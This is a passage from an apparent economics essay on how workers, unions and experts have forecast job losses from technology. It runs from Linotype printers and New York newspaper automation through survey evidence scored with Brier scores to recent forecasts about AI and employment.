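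He studied three other American machines, a stone-planer and two kinds of bottle-making machine, and could not show that cheaper production had raised sales much in any of those cases. He also gave a reason for doubting that it usually would. If wages make up half the price of an article and a machine cuts them by three-quarters, the price would fall by only 37.5% even if the machine cost nothing to buy or run, but sales would have to quadruple to keep every worker employed.

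De Vinne was right about the number of jobs, after a period of losses that he had partly anticipated. He was less fair to the people who lost their jobs. Barnett describes them as mostly older men who could not reach the required speed and had spent their careers setting plain columns of text, which left them unfit for other parts of the trade. Some went to small towns that still set type by hand, and others left printing. As among the telephone operators, older workers lost the most.

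In *The Evolution of the Printing Industry*, published in a radical newspaper, Doughtery (1916) said that the number of workers who had recently lost their jobs to machinery, speed-ups and newspaper mergers would startle conservatives. He gave no number to check.

### How the union won the keyboard

At its 1888 convention, with fewer than 100 machines running in North America, the ITU recommended that its branches recognise typesetting machines and try to have union members operate them at hand compositors' pay. The following year it ruled that only trained printers could work them. Members were slow to learn the machines, and the 1890 convention urged them to do so.

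In February 1891 the Indianapolis branch sent two men to New York to look at the typesetting machine. They found operators setting 3,000 ems an hour and thought 4,000 possible, a forecast that proved close but slightly low. They recommended paying operators by the hour and giving them a shorter day than hand compositors. That summer the national convention adopted both ideas and limited the day to eight hours. It dropped the rules two years later because branches disliked central control, but most local agreements still followed them.

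The branches also accepted lower pay for members learning the machine, and several bought or rented Linotypes for practice. The union kept apprentices off the machines almost entirely until 1903, because young men learned faster and would have taken the jobs that displaced compositors needed.

The ITU's president, William Prescott, advised strongly against trying to undercut the Linotype. He told the 1894 convention that hand rates would have to fall by 40% to 60%, and that almost any unskilled job would then provide a better living. The glass-bottle blowers did try to compete by lowering their rates. They accepted a 45% cut to keep one fruit-jar maker from breaking with their union, but the manufacturer installed machines the next year.

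By 1904, 80% to 90% of union machine operators worked 48 hours a week or less, whereas newspaper compositors had usually worked ten hours a day. Barnett puts operators' hourly pay in the ten largest cities about 20% above what hand compositors had earned in 1891, so they took home about the same for a shorter day. An operator set at least four times as much type in an hour as a hand compositor, so wages per thousand ems had fallen by about 70%. Most of that gain went first to publishers and then to readers. In 1896 a trade journal complained that master printers "foolishly give to the public advantages which should accrue to them".

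Operators found machine work far more exhausting than setting type by hand. For a while the union tried to stop employers from setting a required output, and it forbade members to enter speed contests so that employers wouldn't get exaggerated ideas of what an operator could produce. Women did badly out of the change, making up about 15% of American printers and compositors in 1900 but only 5% of machine operators in 1904.

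### Whether the union saved the trade

If printers made a rule to keep unskilled workers off the machines, and those workers never took them over, the rule may have worked or the printers' fear may have been mistaken. Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, told a federal commission that the ITU's strength had averted a disaster. One of his organisers said that without the union, typists would be running the machines.

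Barnett tested whether union power explained why printers got the Linotype jobs. He looked first at places where the union had no power. Non-union offices could hire anyone, and almost all of them hired printers. So did employers in every other country that adopted the Linotype. Some American publishers had tried unskilled operators in the early years and given up. If the union had been resisting economic pressure, its control should also have weakened over time, but its share of male operators rose from 92% in 1901 to 94.5% in 1904. Barnett's explanation is that the operator's speed set the machine's output, and almost everything a compositor knew was useful at the keyboard. Because each Linotype cost the same to own and maintain however much it produced, a faster operator was worth his higher wage.

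This is a good but imperfect test. Non-union offices could easily hire trained operators because union newspapers had trained so many, as Barnett mentions. If the union had refused to touch the machine, publishers would have had more reason to keep using typists. Still, it seems likely that the machine's need for skill kept printers in work, while the union won its members the shorter day and a gentler transition.

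His comparisons with other trades support that division of the credit. The stonecutters fought the planing machine, and in Chicago they stopped its use entirely for about a year from June 1899. Probably half of the country's stonecutters had lost their trade by 1915. The bottle blowers mostly accepted new machines, as the printers had, but they fared worst of all. An automatic machine that did not require their skill eventually let one worker do what 18 blowers had done, and the number of blowers and semi-automatic machine operators fell from nearly 10,000 in 1907 to about 1,500 in 1924. Neither resistance nor co-operation protected jobs where the machine did not need the craft.

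### Replacing printers with typists, 1919–1974

Employers kept returning to the idea that typists could do printers' work. In 1919, when New York's magazine printers stopped work for a 44-hour week, some publishers produced their issues with typewriters. *The Typewriter Is Not a Typesetter* (2019) reports that this worked to a degree but did not replace typesetters or break their control of the trade, as anti-union publishers had hoped it would. After the Second World War, the *New York Times* prepared for a strike by hiring 350 typists and extra staff, at an estimated $20,000 a week. They used VariTypers, machines that worked like typewriters, to produce a few hundred copies of a 48-page paper. Time's *The Press* described the result as almost the same as the regular edition apart from its larger type.

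A more serious threat came from the teletypesetter, which ran a Linotype from punched paper tape. A typist could punch the tape, even in another building. A memoir in Solidarity's *Recalling the ITU* describes one composing room where the tape section grew and the Linotypes slowly disappeared, while their operators moved to page make-up, the press room or small commercial shops. Photocomposition then replaced metal type with photographed letters, and computers took over fitting words to the column width.

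In New York the union had a virtual veto over automation. Even the foremen in the city's newspaper composing rooms belonged to Local 6 of the ITU, known as Big Six (Freeman, *Working-Class New York*, 2000). Publishers in other cities brought in the new equipment after the war and fought bitter strikes over it, but New York's negotiated first. Under another old rule, some printers set copy they called "bogus", which the office melted down without using (*Bogus! When Typesetters Were Paid To Set Copy That Was Thrown Away*, 2019). Time's *Labor* listed printers among the unions that still fought progress, and called the attitude a milder version of the loom-wreckers' fear.

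The publishers' attempt to get a freer hand led to a 114-day strike, which began on 8 December 1962. Big Six, under its new president Bertram Powers, struck four papers, and the owners of four others locked their workers out. The printers won better pay, a slightly shorter week, strict limits on tape, a ban on tape-related layoffs and a share of the savings from tape. A couple of years later Powers demanded half the wage savings from a typesetting computer at the *New York Post*. The paper's publisher, Dorothy Schiff, called this "enormous tribute", according to Time's *Unions*, and went back to Linotypes after a week's trial.

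Powers expected large job losses and wanted compensation for them. Outside experts, meanwhile, said that automation would not reduce the demand for labour. Their forecast looked excellent for a while for New York as a whole, where unemployment fell from 5.3% in 1963 to 3.1% in 1969, but it had little bearing on printers. In 1966, to settle a strike at the newly merged *World Journal Tribune*, Powers agreed to eliminate 400 printers' jobs. The paper's president was pleased, and told *Time* that the settlement was expensive in money but not in men. The paper closed the following year.

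In September 1973 Powers dressed as an apprentice to get into a trade show and see the latest photocomposing equipment. According to History of Information, he asked a salesman whether the equipment was worthwhile, and the salesman replied that it was good enough to make union printers irrelevant. This proved true at the *Daily News* eight months later, when managers found during a printers' slowdown that they could publish the paper, at two million copies a day, without the printers.

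After an 18-day lockout, Big Six signed an eleven-year contract with the *News* and the *Times*. The publishers guaranteed jobs for life to every regular printer and full-time substitute, 1,785 in all and 810 at the *Times*, according to History of Information's *"The New York Times" and "NY Daily News" Introduce Typesetting Automation*. In return the union gave up all control over automation and most of its work rules. Printers who retired got a bonus of $2,500. The *Times* set its last Linotype edition on 2 July 1978, and within a few years the composing rooms were what Freeman calls "ghost towns". The ITU survived only by merging into the Communications Workers of America.

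### Wapping, 1986

London's newspaper printers had comparable control over their composing rooms but lost it much faster. In January 1986 Rupert Murdoch's News International moved its four national papers, including *The Times* and *The Sun*, to a plant at Wapping in east London that it had equipped in secret. The print unions had been seeking job security guarantees. More than 5,000 of their members went on strike, and the company dismissed them.

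The plant kept running despite the strike. Members of the electricians' union helped to operate it, journalists typed their articles directly into the computer system, and lorries carried the papers past the picket line. The courts seized union funds over illegal picketing. When the unions called off the strike in February 1987, the printers had won some compensation but lost their old jobs.

Only New York's printers got lifetime jobs, though both groups faced an employer who could publish without them. Timing probably explains much of the difference. The *Daily News* could bring out a paper in an emergency in 1974, but the *Times* needed four more years to convert and had good reason to make concessions to avoid a strike in the meantime. News International had finished its conversion before the strike began. Britain had also tightened its strike laws in the preceding years.

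### Why the second machine was different

Demand for newspapers did not save printers' jobs after 1960 as it had after 1897. The eight New York dailies that stopped publishing in the winter of 1962 had been reduced to three big papers by 1974. Even a boom in print would have helped less than it had in the 1890s. Once computers could turn reporters' own keystrokes into type, a longer newspaper needed more reporters but no compositors. Cheaper typesetting after 1974 could therefore greatly increase the amount of type produced without creating jobs for printers.

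The most important difference between the two machines is that the Linotype made the compositor's knowledge more productive, while the computer was programmed with much of it, including spacing and line breaking. The work that remained went to other people. Hochwald, an anthropologist who studied New York newspapers after the change, found that skilled manual jobs traditionally held by men had given way to clerical "women's work" and to professional and technical jobs. Typists were now doing the work, as employers had been promising since the 1890s.

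The introduction to *As the Ink Fades* (Neuschatz, 2017), an interview about the union's decline, attributes that decline to the ITU's inability to adapt as printing moved onto office workers' desks. That seems harsh, because the union had adapted in 1889 by claiming the new machine for its members, which it could do because employers wanted those members at the keyboard anyway. By the 1980s, the same strategy would have required claiming the keyboard of every office worker in the country.

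### Contracts as forecasts

The concessions union leaders make in contracts are better evidence of what they expect than their public statements. Leaders say many things in public that they do not expect to happen, but a mistaken concession costs their members money.

| Agreement | What the union conceded | What its members got | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linotype rules and pay scales, 1889–1904 | Lower pay while learning | Printers at the machines, usually an eight-hour day | As many newspaper printers by about 1900 as before |
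| Pacific docks, 1960 | Rules on gang sizes and the handling of cargo | No layoffs, minimum earnings, early retirement | Growing trade kept the registered men busy |
| New York newspapers, 1963 | Limited use of tape | No layoffs from tape, a share of the savings | Linotypes at the *Times* until 1978 |
| New York docks, 1964 | Smaller gangs | Pay for 1,600 hours a year | 35,000 registered men in 1954, about 8,000 in 1989 |
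| New York newspapers, 1974 | All control over automation | Jobs for life for about 1,800 people | Nearly empty composing rooms within a few years |

In the 1890s the ITU bargained over who would work the machine, how long and for what pay, terms worth having only if the job lasts. In 1963 Powers bargained over the speed of the change and a share of the proceeds, as if he thought the machine was coming but could be delayed. By 1974 he had stopped bargaining about the work at all. The contract protected named people until they retired but nobody after them, which amounts to a prediction that the trade would end with its present members, as it did.

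The Pacific dockworkers' agreement of 1960 is an in-between case. Their union, led by Harry Bridges, gave up rules that had kept large gangs on the ships, and the employers paid into a fund for early pensions and guaranteed earnings. Bridges evidently expected fewer dockworkers, but Pacific trade grew so fast that the union hardly needed the earnings guarantee over the next few years. The job losses came later than the terms implied, when containers spread. On the New York docks, which had a similar agreement from 1964, the number of men fell by more than three-quarters in 35 years while the cargo they moved rose by half.

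As the dockworkers' case shows, a contract is an imperfect forecast because people also insure against things they think unlikely. Suppose a printer would lose $40,000 over his life if his trade closed, and he gives up a pay rise worth $10,000 for a guarantee. If he cares only about the average result, he must think the chance of closure is at least one in four. If he has a mortgage and dreads the loss, he might accept the same bargain even if he thinks the chance is only one in ten. So we can infer from the guarantee that he took the danger seriously, but not how likely he thought it was.

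Bargaining power also distorts the evidence. A veto over new machinery is worth little once the publisher can print without the union, so Powers gave up less in 1974 than the contract suggests. A union also answers to its present members, so its leaders might sacrifice future jobs without believing that those jobs would disappear anyway.

The *Times* and the *News* must have expected very large savings from computers, because they agreed to keep nearly all of their 1,785 printers for years and paid extra to those who would leave sooner. Printing was a trade for life. If the printers' careers lasted forty years and their ages were evenly spread, ordinary retirement would have removed only about 130 of them in three years. If they had left as fast as telephone operators did, fewer than 400 would have remained by then, and a lifetime guarantee would have cost little.

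### Warnings that change the outcome

A printer who said in 1962 that computers would take his job was making a conditional forecast, with an unstated "unless we stop them." The union did stop them for a time. *Bogus!* dates the *Times*'s first plan for computerised typesetting to 1964, and the newspaper finished the change in 1978. A printer who was 50 in 1964 was 64 by then, and could have retired without seeing what he feared. As with the Swing rioters, the delay does not make his forecast wrong.

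This reasoning is risky because it can excuse any failed prediction, since somebody usually protested. The printers' record suggests that we can judge whether protest prevented a predicted loss by looking at places where it had no force. Non-union offices also hired printers to run the Linotype, so the fear of unskilled operators was mostly mistaken and the rule against them deserves little credit. Publishers in other cities pushed through the new computer equipment while New York's still held back. The predicted loss did occur in those cities, and the union probably caused the delay in New York.

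Resistance can also cause the job losses that workers predict. Time's *Newspapers* held that the 114-day strike hastened the closure of the *New York Mirror* in October 1963. Printers there lost their jobs after a strike meant to protect them from tape. Their forecast would look correct if we only counted jobs, although no machine had replaced them. It is hard to say how many papers closed because of the strikes, since some were already losing money.

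The same problem applies to the reassuring forecasts. De Vinne's prediction came true partly because the union trained his future operators, and the publishers who promised in 1974 that nobody would suffer kept their promise only because Powers had made them put it in writing.

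## Surveys and published projections: how often workers and experts were right

New York's printers took computers seriously enough to bargain for lifetime jobs, but we can't tell from their contract whether they put the danger at one in ten or nine in ten. Since the 1990s, interviewers in several countries have asked workers to estimate their chance of losing their job and gone back later to find out who had lost one. These surveys mostly cover job loss from any cause over a year or two, so they test how well people foresee trouble at their own workplace, a narrower skill than foreseeing twenty years of decline in a trade.

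### Scoring a probability

People are well calibrated if events happen as often as they predict. Of the workers who give themselves a 20% chance of losing their job, one in five should lose it. But calibration alone is a weak test. A statistician who knows that 3% of workers lose their jobs each year can tell every worker "3%" and be perfectly calibrated without helping any of them decide whether to look for other work.

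The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, also rewards people for telling the cases apart:

Brier score = average of (probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a firm dismisses one of its ten workers during the year. An economist who knows the usual rate gives each worker a 10% chance of dismissal. Her error is 0.9 for the dismissed worker and 0.1 for each of the other nine, so her average squared error is (0.81 + 9 × 0.01) ÷ 10 = 0.09. Three of the workers, including the one dismissed, had put their own chance at 50%, and the other seven had said zero. Their average squared error is (3 × 0.25) ÷ 10 = 0.075, which is better. As a group, the workers expected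 15% to lose their jobs when only 10% did, but they had narrowed the risk to three people. If two more workers had said 50%, the group's average squared error would have been 0.125, worse than the economist's.

### What workers said about their own jobs

The Health and Retirement Study follows Americans over 50 and their spouses, and has asked workers for the percent chance that they will lose their job in the next 12 months. Hendren (2017), in *Knowledge of Future Job Loss and Implications for Unemployment Insurance*, compared 26,640 answers from 1992 to 2013 with the job losses that followed. He counted only involuntary losses and left out people who quit or retired. Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, made the same comparison with national surveys of German and Australian workers.

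| Who answered | Period they were asked about | Average answer | Lost their job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Americans, 1992–2013 | One year | 15.7% | 3.1% |
| Germans, 1999–2005 | Two years | 21.4% | 9.7% |
| Australians, 2001–07 | One year | 10.1% | 4.9% |

Workers overestimated their risk of losing their jobs about twofold in Germany and Australia and fivefold in the United States. Hendren's figures imply a Brier score of roughly 0.095 for the American answers (lower is better). Giving every worker a 3.1% chance of job loss would have scored about 0.030, as would predicting that nobody would lose a job.

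Workers' answers still helped predict job loss. Among Americans of similar age, pay, occupation and length of service, each extra ten points in a worker's answer went with an actual rate of job loss about 0.8 points higher. If the statistician scaled down every worker's answer to match this relationship, her score would improve slightly, to about 0.029. The gain is small because few people lose their jobs in any one year, and even those who had reason to worry usually kept theirs. Stephens (2003), in *Job Loss Expectations, Realizations, and Household Consumption Behavior*, had already found that workers' expectations predicted later displacement. He also found little evidence that households that expected the loss cut their spending any less when it happened.

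Workers' predictions were least reliable when they were certain. In Germany, 42% of workers who put their chance of losing their job at 100% lost it within two years, as did 5.9% of those who put it at zero. Some people may have misunderstood the question, since in about 5% of the Australian answers, the chances of losing the job and of leaving it voluntarily added up to more than 100%.

Dickerson and Green found that Australians who feared losing their jobs were barely more likely to quit, so resigning before dismissal probably explains little of the workers' error. Only another 1.9% of the Australians lost their jobs in the second year, and those who had been most afraid were no more likely to be among them, so the workers do not seem to have been right about the danger and wrong only about the date. Careless answers probably explain part of the error. If the true chance is 3%, such an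 answer can be 50 points too high but only three points too low, so mistakes raise the average. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* (2021), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper that uses the same Australian survey, suggests that people who feel threatened may also work harder to keep their jobs, which would make their forecasts less accurate.

Families acted on these fears. In the American data, spouses of workers who put the chance of losing their job above 50% were two percentage points more likely to have started work since the previous interview than spouses of workers who put it at zero. This is a large difference, since only 3.9% of spouses started work between interviews. It was just as large among families in which the worker then kept the job. In another American survey, households cut their spending on food by 2.7% one to two years before their main earner became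 unemployed.

Insurers have learned that workers know things about their jobs that outsiders can't see. The company PayCheck Guardian began selling insurance against job loss in 2008 and stopped in 2009, and industry consultants blamed customers who knew their own situation better than the insurer did. Hendren estimates that an insurer would have to charge at least 70% more than the expected payout to break even, and probably over 300% more, because the workers in most danger would be the first to buy. He estimates that workers would pay at most around 60% extra, which is too little for an insurer to break even.

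Workers gain this inside knowledge late. Hendren estimates that they learn about 80% of what they will know about a coming job loss in the last year before it happens, and only about 10% in the year before that. A New York printer in 1973 may have known quite well whether his own composing room was in danger, but Hendren's method gives no reason to think that in 1963 he could have named the date. His union president, who watched the machines more closely than most, was bargaining over tape at the time.

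### East Germany in 1991

Workers might be too gloomy in ordinary years because they are preparing for extraordinary ones. German reunification offers a test, since a large part of a whole workforce lost its jobs soon after interviewers had asked it what it expected. Emmler and Fitzenberger (2021), in *Temporary Overpessimism*, compared what East German workers said in 1991 about the next two years with what then happened to them. Job loss here means at least a month of unemployment or early retirement. The published shares imply roughly this outcome for every 100 workers:

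| | Lost their job | Kept their job |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to lose it | 22 | 27 |
| Expected to keep it | 10 | 41 |

Even in a mass layoff, the workers were too pessimistic. About half expected to lose their jobs, and just under a third did. Their predictions were right 63% of the time, while predicting that nobody would lose a job would have been right 68% of the time. But the workers who expected to lose their jobs were more likely to lose them (45%) than those who expected to keep them (20%).

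Emmler and Fitzenberger trace much of the excess pessimism to how workers interpreted bad news about their employer. In 1991, 64% of workers expected their firm to employ fewer people in a year's time, and many firms were indeed shrinking. Workers who expected this raised their estimate of their own risk of job loss far more than was warranted. Unemployment had barely existed in East Germany, so they had no experience of how many people a shrinking firm keeps. By 1996 their expectations matched the actual rate of job loss, partly because the economy had stabilised and partly because they had learned to separate the firm's prospects from their own.

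Workers in an old trade facing its first machine are probably in a similar position. They can see that the work will shrink, but they have never seen how the losses fall on individuals. Australian evidence suggests that experience doesn't entirely correct workers' misjudgment of their own risk. *Job Loss, Subjective Expectations and Household Spending* reports that workers' fears rose by more than their actual risk in the downturn of 2001 and again in the global financial crisis.

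### Finding the next job

The economists' case has always depended less on whether workers lose their jobs than on whether they find new ones, and on this point workers err in the opposite direction. In *Job Seekers' Perceptions and Employment Prospects*, Mueller, Spinnewijn and Topa (2020) used a monthly Federal Reserve Bank of New York survey that included 948 unemployed Americans between 2012 and 2019. On average, these job seekers put their chance of finding work within three months at about 48%, but only about 40% found it.

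Almost all the excess optimism came from people who had been out of work for a long time. Job seekers judged their chances correctly in the first three months of unemployment. Those who stayed unemployed did not lower their estimates as the months passed, although the long-term unemployed found jobs at about half the rate of the recently unemployed. In a separate survey in New Jersey in 2009–10, people on unemployment benefit became more hopeful by about two points for each month they searched. Mueller and colleagues calculate that correct beliefs would reduce the share of the unemployed still out of work after six months by two or three percentage points, because people with poor prospects would search differently.

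Despite this bias, job seekers were better forecasters than people in work. Those who gave the lowest estimates found work 18% of the time, and those who gave the highest found it 72% of the time. The published figures imply a Brier score of about 0.235, slightly better than the 0.244 from predicting the average rate for everyone. Finding work is common, so moderate exaggeration reduces accuracy less than it does for job loss, and the job seekers knew a good deal about how their chances compared with one another's.

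Workers also overestimate how good their next job will be. Dickerson and Green compared what Australians had said before losing their jobs with their pay a year later. About two-thirds had expected to find a job as good as the old one, but just under half got one, counting any job that paid at least 90% of the old wage. Of the Germans who had said it would be easy to find an equally good job, fewer than half did, while nearly one in five of those who had called it almost impossible found one.

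These Australians are more like McCulloch's displaced workers, who simply move to another trade, than like the petitioners of 1786 or 1817, who expected every other trade to be full. Economic conditions may explain the difference, since most of the Australians lost their jobs in a growing economy and could reasonably hope that their next employer would pay as well, while the croppers wrote their petition in a slump.

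### Fear of AI, checked against layoffs

Few researchers have compared workers' fear of a particular machine with what happened afterward. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) come closest. At the end of 2025, US workers in their survey put their chance of losing their job to generative AI within two years at 20% on average, about the same as workers' usual risk of losing a job for any reason. The researchers also compared occupations more and less exposed to the technology, and found no statistically significant change in layoffs or job postings in the more exposed ones.

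They conclude that the data do not support the fears. That is a fair reading of the labour market up to mid-2026, but the workers' fears cover a two-year period that runs until the end of 2027. The comparison is also between occupations, so it can't show whether the individuals who worried most were the ones who lost their jobs. If workers exaggerate this danger as much as they exaggerate job loss in general, 20% would imply actual job losses of between 4% and 10%. Nobody knows whether the same adjustment applies to a new technology, and even 4% would be more than six million Americans.

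How people answer depends heavily on the question. Makridis's *Using AI More Does Not Reassure Workers, Managers Do* reports that in Gallup's surveys, only 3% to 4% of workers have usually called it very likely that technology will eliminate their job within five years. By early 2026, 19% called it at least somewhat likely. Workers who used AI daily or several times a week were more than twice as likely to be among the most worried, and people in exposed occupations worried more than others. Employees who strongly agreed that their organisation respected them or cared about their wellbeing were six to seven points less likely to fear for their jobs. They may be mistaking good treatment for job security, or good managers may be less inclined to replace people.

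Workers are much more worried about their industry than about their own jobs. In the Boston Fed's *Workers’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*, published in September 2026, 3% of respondents in trade, manufacturing and transport were concerned about their own jobs, while 65% anticipated layoffs or fewer jobs in their industry. These Americans expect the trouble in their industry to affect other people, whereas the East Germans of 1991 saw trouble at their firms and expected to be hurt by it themselves.

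### Experts who expected mass unemployment

In August 1949 the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Auto Workers. Wiener expected computing machines to lead to factories without employees, and he wrote that under the existing industrial system the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous". He expected a critical situation in ten to twenty years, or large-scale industrial unemployment within two years if a war forced industry to replace the men it lost to the armed forces.

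Neither version of Wiener's forecast came true for the country as a whole. The Korean War began in June 1950, and in 1952 US unemployment was 3%. Between 1959 and 1969, when the crisis should have arrived, annual unemployment never rose above 6.7%, and it ended at 3.5%. Wiener was less wrong about some of Reuther's members. The historian Thomas Sugrue recorded that the workforce at Ford's River Rouge complex, near Detroit, fell from about 85,000 in 1945 to 30,000 in 1960, as the company automated and moved work to other plants.

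In March 1964 a group that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum called *The Triple Revolution*. The signatories argued that computers and self-regulating machines were creating a system of "almost unlimited productive capacity which requires progressively less human labor". Since jobs would no longer distribute income, they wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income as a right. Over the next five years US employment rose by more than eight million and unemployment fell from 5.2% to 3.5%. Tax cuts and spending on the war in Vietnam contributed to the boom, but even with that help the economy could not have absorbed so many people if it had needed progressively less labour.

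Congress set up a commission on automation in the same year, and Johnson appointed employers, economists and union leaders to it, including Reuther. In 1966 the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work". Its members blamed the high unemployment of the previous decade on weak demand and expected adequate spending to cure it. Unemployment did fall in the late 1960s, for the reason they gave. They also recommended public jobs for people who couldn't find work and a minimum income for families. The experts of the 1960s who were alarmed about automation asked for income support too, though for different reasons.

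The commission's forecast was harder to prove wrong than Wiener's because it was conditional, so its supporters could attribute any year of high unemployment to weak demand rather than machines. When unemployment reached 8.5% in 1975, they could blame the recession that followed the rise in oil prices, probably correctly.

Herbert Simon, a pioneer of AI who later won the Nobel prize in economics, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. He expected people to remain fully employed anyway, because they would do whatever they were relatively best at. The machines of 1985 were nowhere near that capable. Most people in the US who wanted work still had jobs, but this is little evidence for or against his economic argument, because the machines it assumed did not exist.

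Carl Frey and Michael Osborne published the best-known estimate of the next half-century in 2013. They and machine-learning researchers sorted 70 occupations by hand and labeled 37 of them fully automatable. An algorithm then learned how those labels related to nine features of the work, such as the need for manual dexterity or persuasion, and gave each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. Occupations with a probability of 70% or more employed 47% of American workers.

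Frey and Osborne estimated how many jobs machines could do, and explicitly declined to predict how many employers would automate. Many people still read the estimate as a forecast that nearly half of all jobs would disappear. The paper did mention a period, "over some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", but US employers added about 20 million jobs in the first ten of those years, which contradicts the popular reading. In 2016, researchers for the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, objected to the method. They looked at the tasks that individual workers did rather than at whole occupations, and put the share of US jobs at high risk at 9%.

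Neither estimate can be given a Brier score until someone defines what counts as automating an occupation and sets a deadline. The second decade after Frey and Osborne's 2013 paper ends in 2033, and AI can now do far more of an accountant's work than the software of 2013 could. Frey and Osborne may prove roughly right about technical feasibility, but the readers who expected mass unemployment by the early 2020s were wrong.

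### Official projections and the China shock

Government statisticians leave a better record, because they publish numbers with dates for every occupation and later check them. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment about ten years ahead. Its staff reviewed the projections for 1996 to 2006 and found that they were more accurate than simple extrapolation, though they missed the housing bubble and the rise in oil prices.

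The projections for 2000 to 2010 did much worse. In November 2001 the Bureau projected that total employment would grow from about 146 million in 2000 to 168 million in 2010. Employment in 2010, after the financial crisis, was about 143 million, so the projection was 17% too high. The Bureau doesn't try to forecast recessions, and its economists assume a healthy labour market in the target year. That assumption is defensible for career advice, but it means these projections can't settle whether there will be enough work.

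The manufacturing error is harder to excuse. Factories had shed about 600,000 jobs in the 1990s, and the Bureau expected them to regain nearly all of these by 2010, a rise of 3%. Instead, manufacturing employment fell by a third. A forecast that simply extended the losses of the 1990s would have got the direction right, though it would also have underestimated the size of the loss.

China joined the World Trade Organization the month after the Bureau published those figures. This case concerns trade rather than machines, but the workers had to make the same adjustment. Most economists had expected trade with low-wage countries to do little harm to American workers as a whole, and had assumed that displaced factory workers would move to other industries or towns. In 2013 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local labour markets that made goods China was beginning to export with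 markets that did not. Where competition from Chinese imports grew most, manufacturing jobs disappeared, unemployment rose, wages fell outside the factories as well, and few people moved away. They attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to these imports, and later found that the damage to the worst-hit places had lasted until at least 2019. Paul Krugman, who had written about trade and wages in the 1990s, acknowledged in 2019 that he and his colleagues had focused on national averages and missed the effect on particular communities. Consumers did gain, so economists could have been right about prices even if a furniture worker in North Carolina was right about his town.

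### What each side could see

Workers in these surveys knew roughly who was in danger at their own workplace, usually within a year of the event, but had a poor sense of how often such dangers come true. A statistician can easily supply that average rate, and the scaled-down American answers suggest that it can be combined with the workers' ranking of who is most at risk. Neither workers nor statisticians would have known in 1924 that doctors in Lowell were about to start hiring stenographers, though an economist who had studied earlier cases would have thought some such demand possible.

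The old petitioners had a motive to exaggerate, but some of their exaggeration may have been sincere. The people in these surveys gained nothing by sounding worried, yet they overstated their danger by a factor of two to five. Self-interest can also lead workers to understate their danger, since a job seeker who admits that his prospects are poor may have to accept lower pay or leave town.

Some experts also had a stake in their forecasts. The signatories of *The Triple Revolution* wanted a guaranteed income and argued for it by predicting mass unemployment. Wiener had no obvious reason to exaggerate, and in the same letter he offered to work with the union. The Bureau's economists face a milder problem, because jobseekers and colleges need a number for every occupation, however uncertain the projection is.

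Selection affects the records of workers' and experts' predictions differently. Surveys can ask only people with jobs how likely they are to lose them, and Dickerson and Green point out that workers who correctly predict their dismissal may have no job by the next interview and so drop out of some comparisons. This would make workers look like worse forecasters than they are. Expert predictions enter the record when a newspaper or politician finds them striking, which favours alarming predictions and, later, memorable failures. Official projections avoid this because the Bureau publishes a figure for every occupation before anyone knows which ones will shrink.

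## Forecasts about AI and jobs, and the first employment data

Economists have now published numerical forecasts about AI, as the Bureau of Labor Statistics does for each occupation. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked 560 people for forecasts for 2030 and 2050. We can already compare some of these forecasts, and the stronger claims of company leaders, with four years of employment data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

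### Three scenarios for 2030

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI specialists from companies and policy institutes, 401 members of the public and 38 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. The questions took eight hours on average, which may be why only about 3% of the 4,866 experts they approached finished. The economists who finished were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers reweighted their answers. Only two were on the survey's list of famous economists.

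Respondents first judged which of three descriptions would best fit AI at the end of 2030:

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take five days, and driverless taxis can go anywhere that human drivers can.
- **Rapid progress:** AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. It outperforms all freelance programmers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerks.

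An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. The scenarios described what AI could do, and respondents had to judge how quickly employers would use it. On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%.

They then forecast the economy taking everything into account, and again assuming each scenario. The main measure of work was the participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The table gives each group's median forecast.

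| Group | 2030 | 2030, if rapid | 2050 | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Although the economists thought moderate or rapid AI progress was more likely than not, they expected the economy to grow by 2.5% a year, barely faster than the 2.4% of the previous five years. With rapid progress, they expected growth of 3.3% in the late 2020s and 3.5% in the late 2040s, when AI specialists expected 5.3%. The economists' most common reason for expecting so little growth was that new technologies take time to raise productivity. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to do so. The dial telephone is another example of such a delay. The economists also mentioned an ageing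 population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

Participation would fall as the population aged even without AI, so Karger and colleagues estimated AI's effect by comparing economists' forecasts for slow and rapid progress. For 2050 the economists expected participation of 59.2% with slow progress and 55.0% with rapid progress. Among 270 million adults, that gap of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. The Congressional Budget Office expects participation of about 62% in 2050, and compared with that forecast, the shortfall under rapid progress would be about 19 million people. The economists may expect ageing to have a larger effect than the Budget Office does, or they may think that even slow AI progress will push some people out of work.

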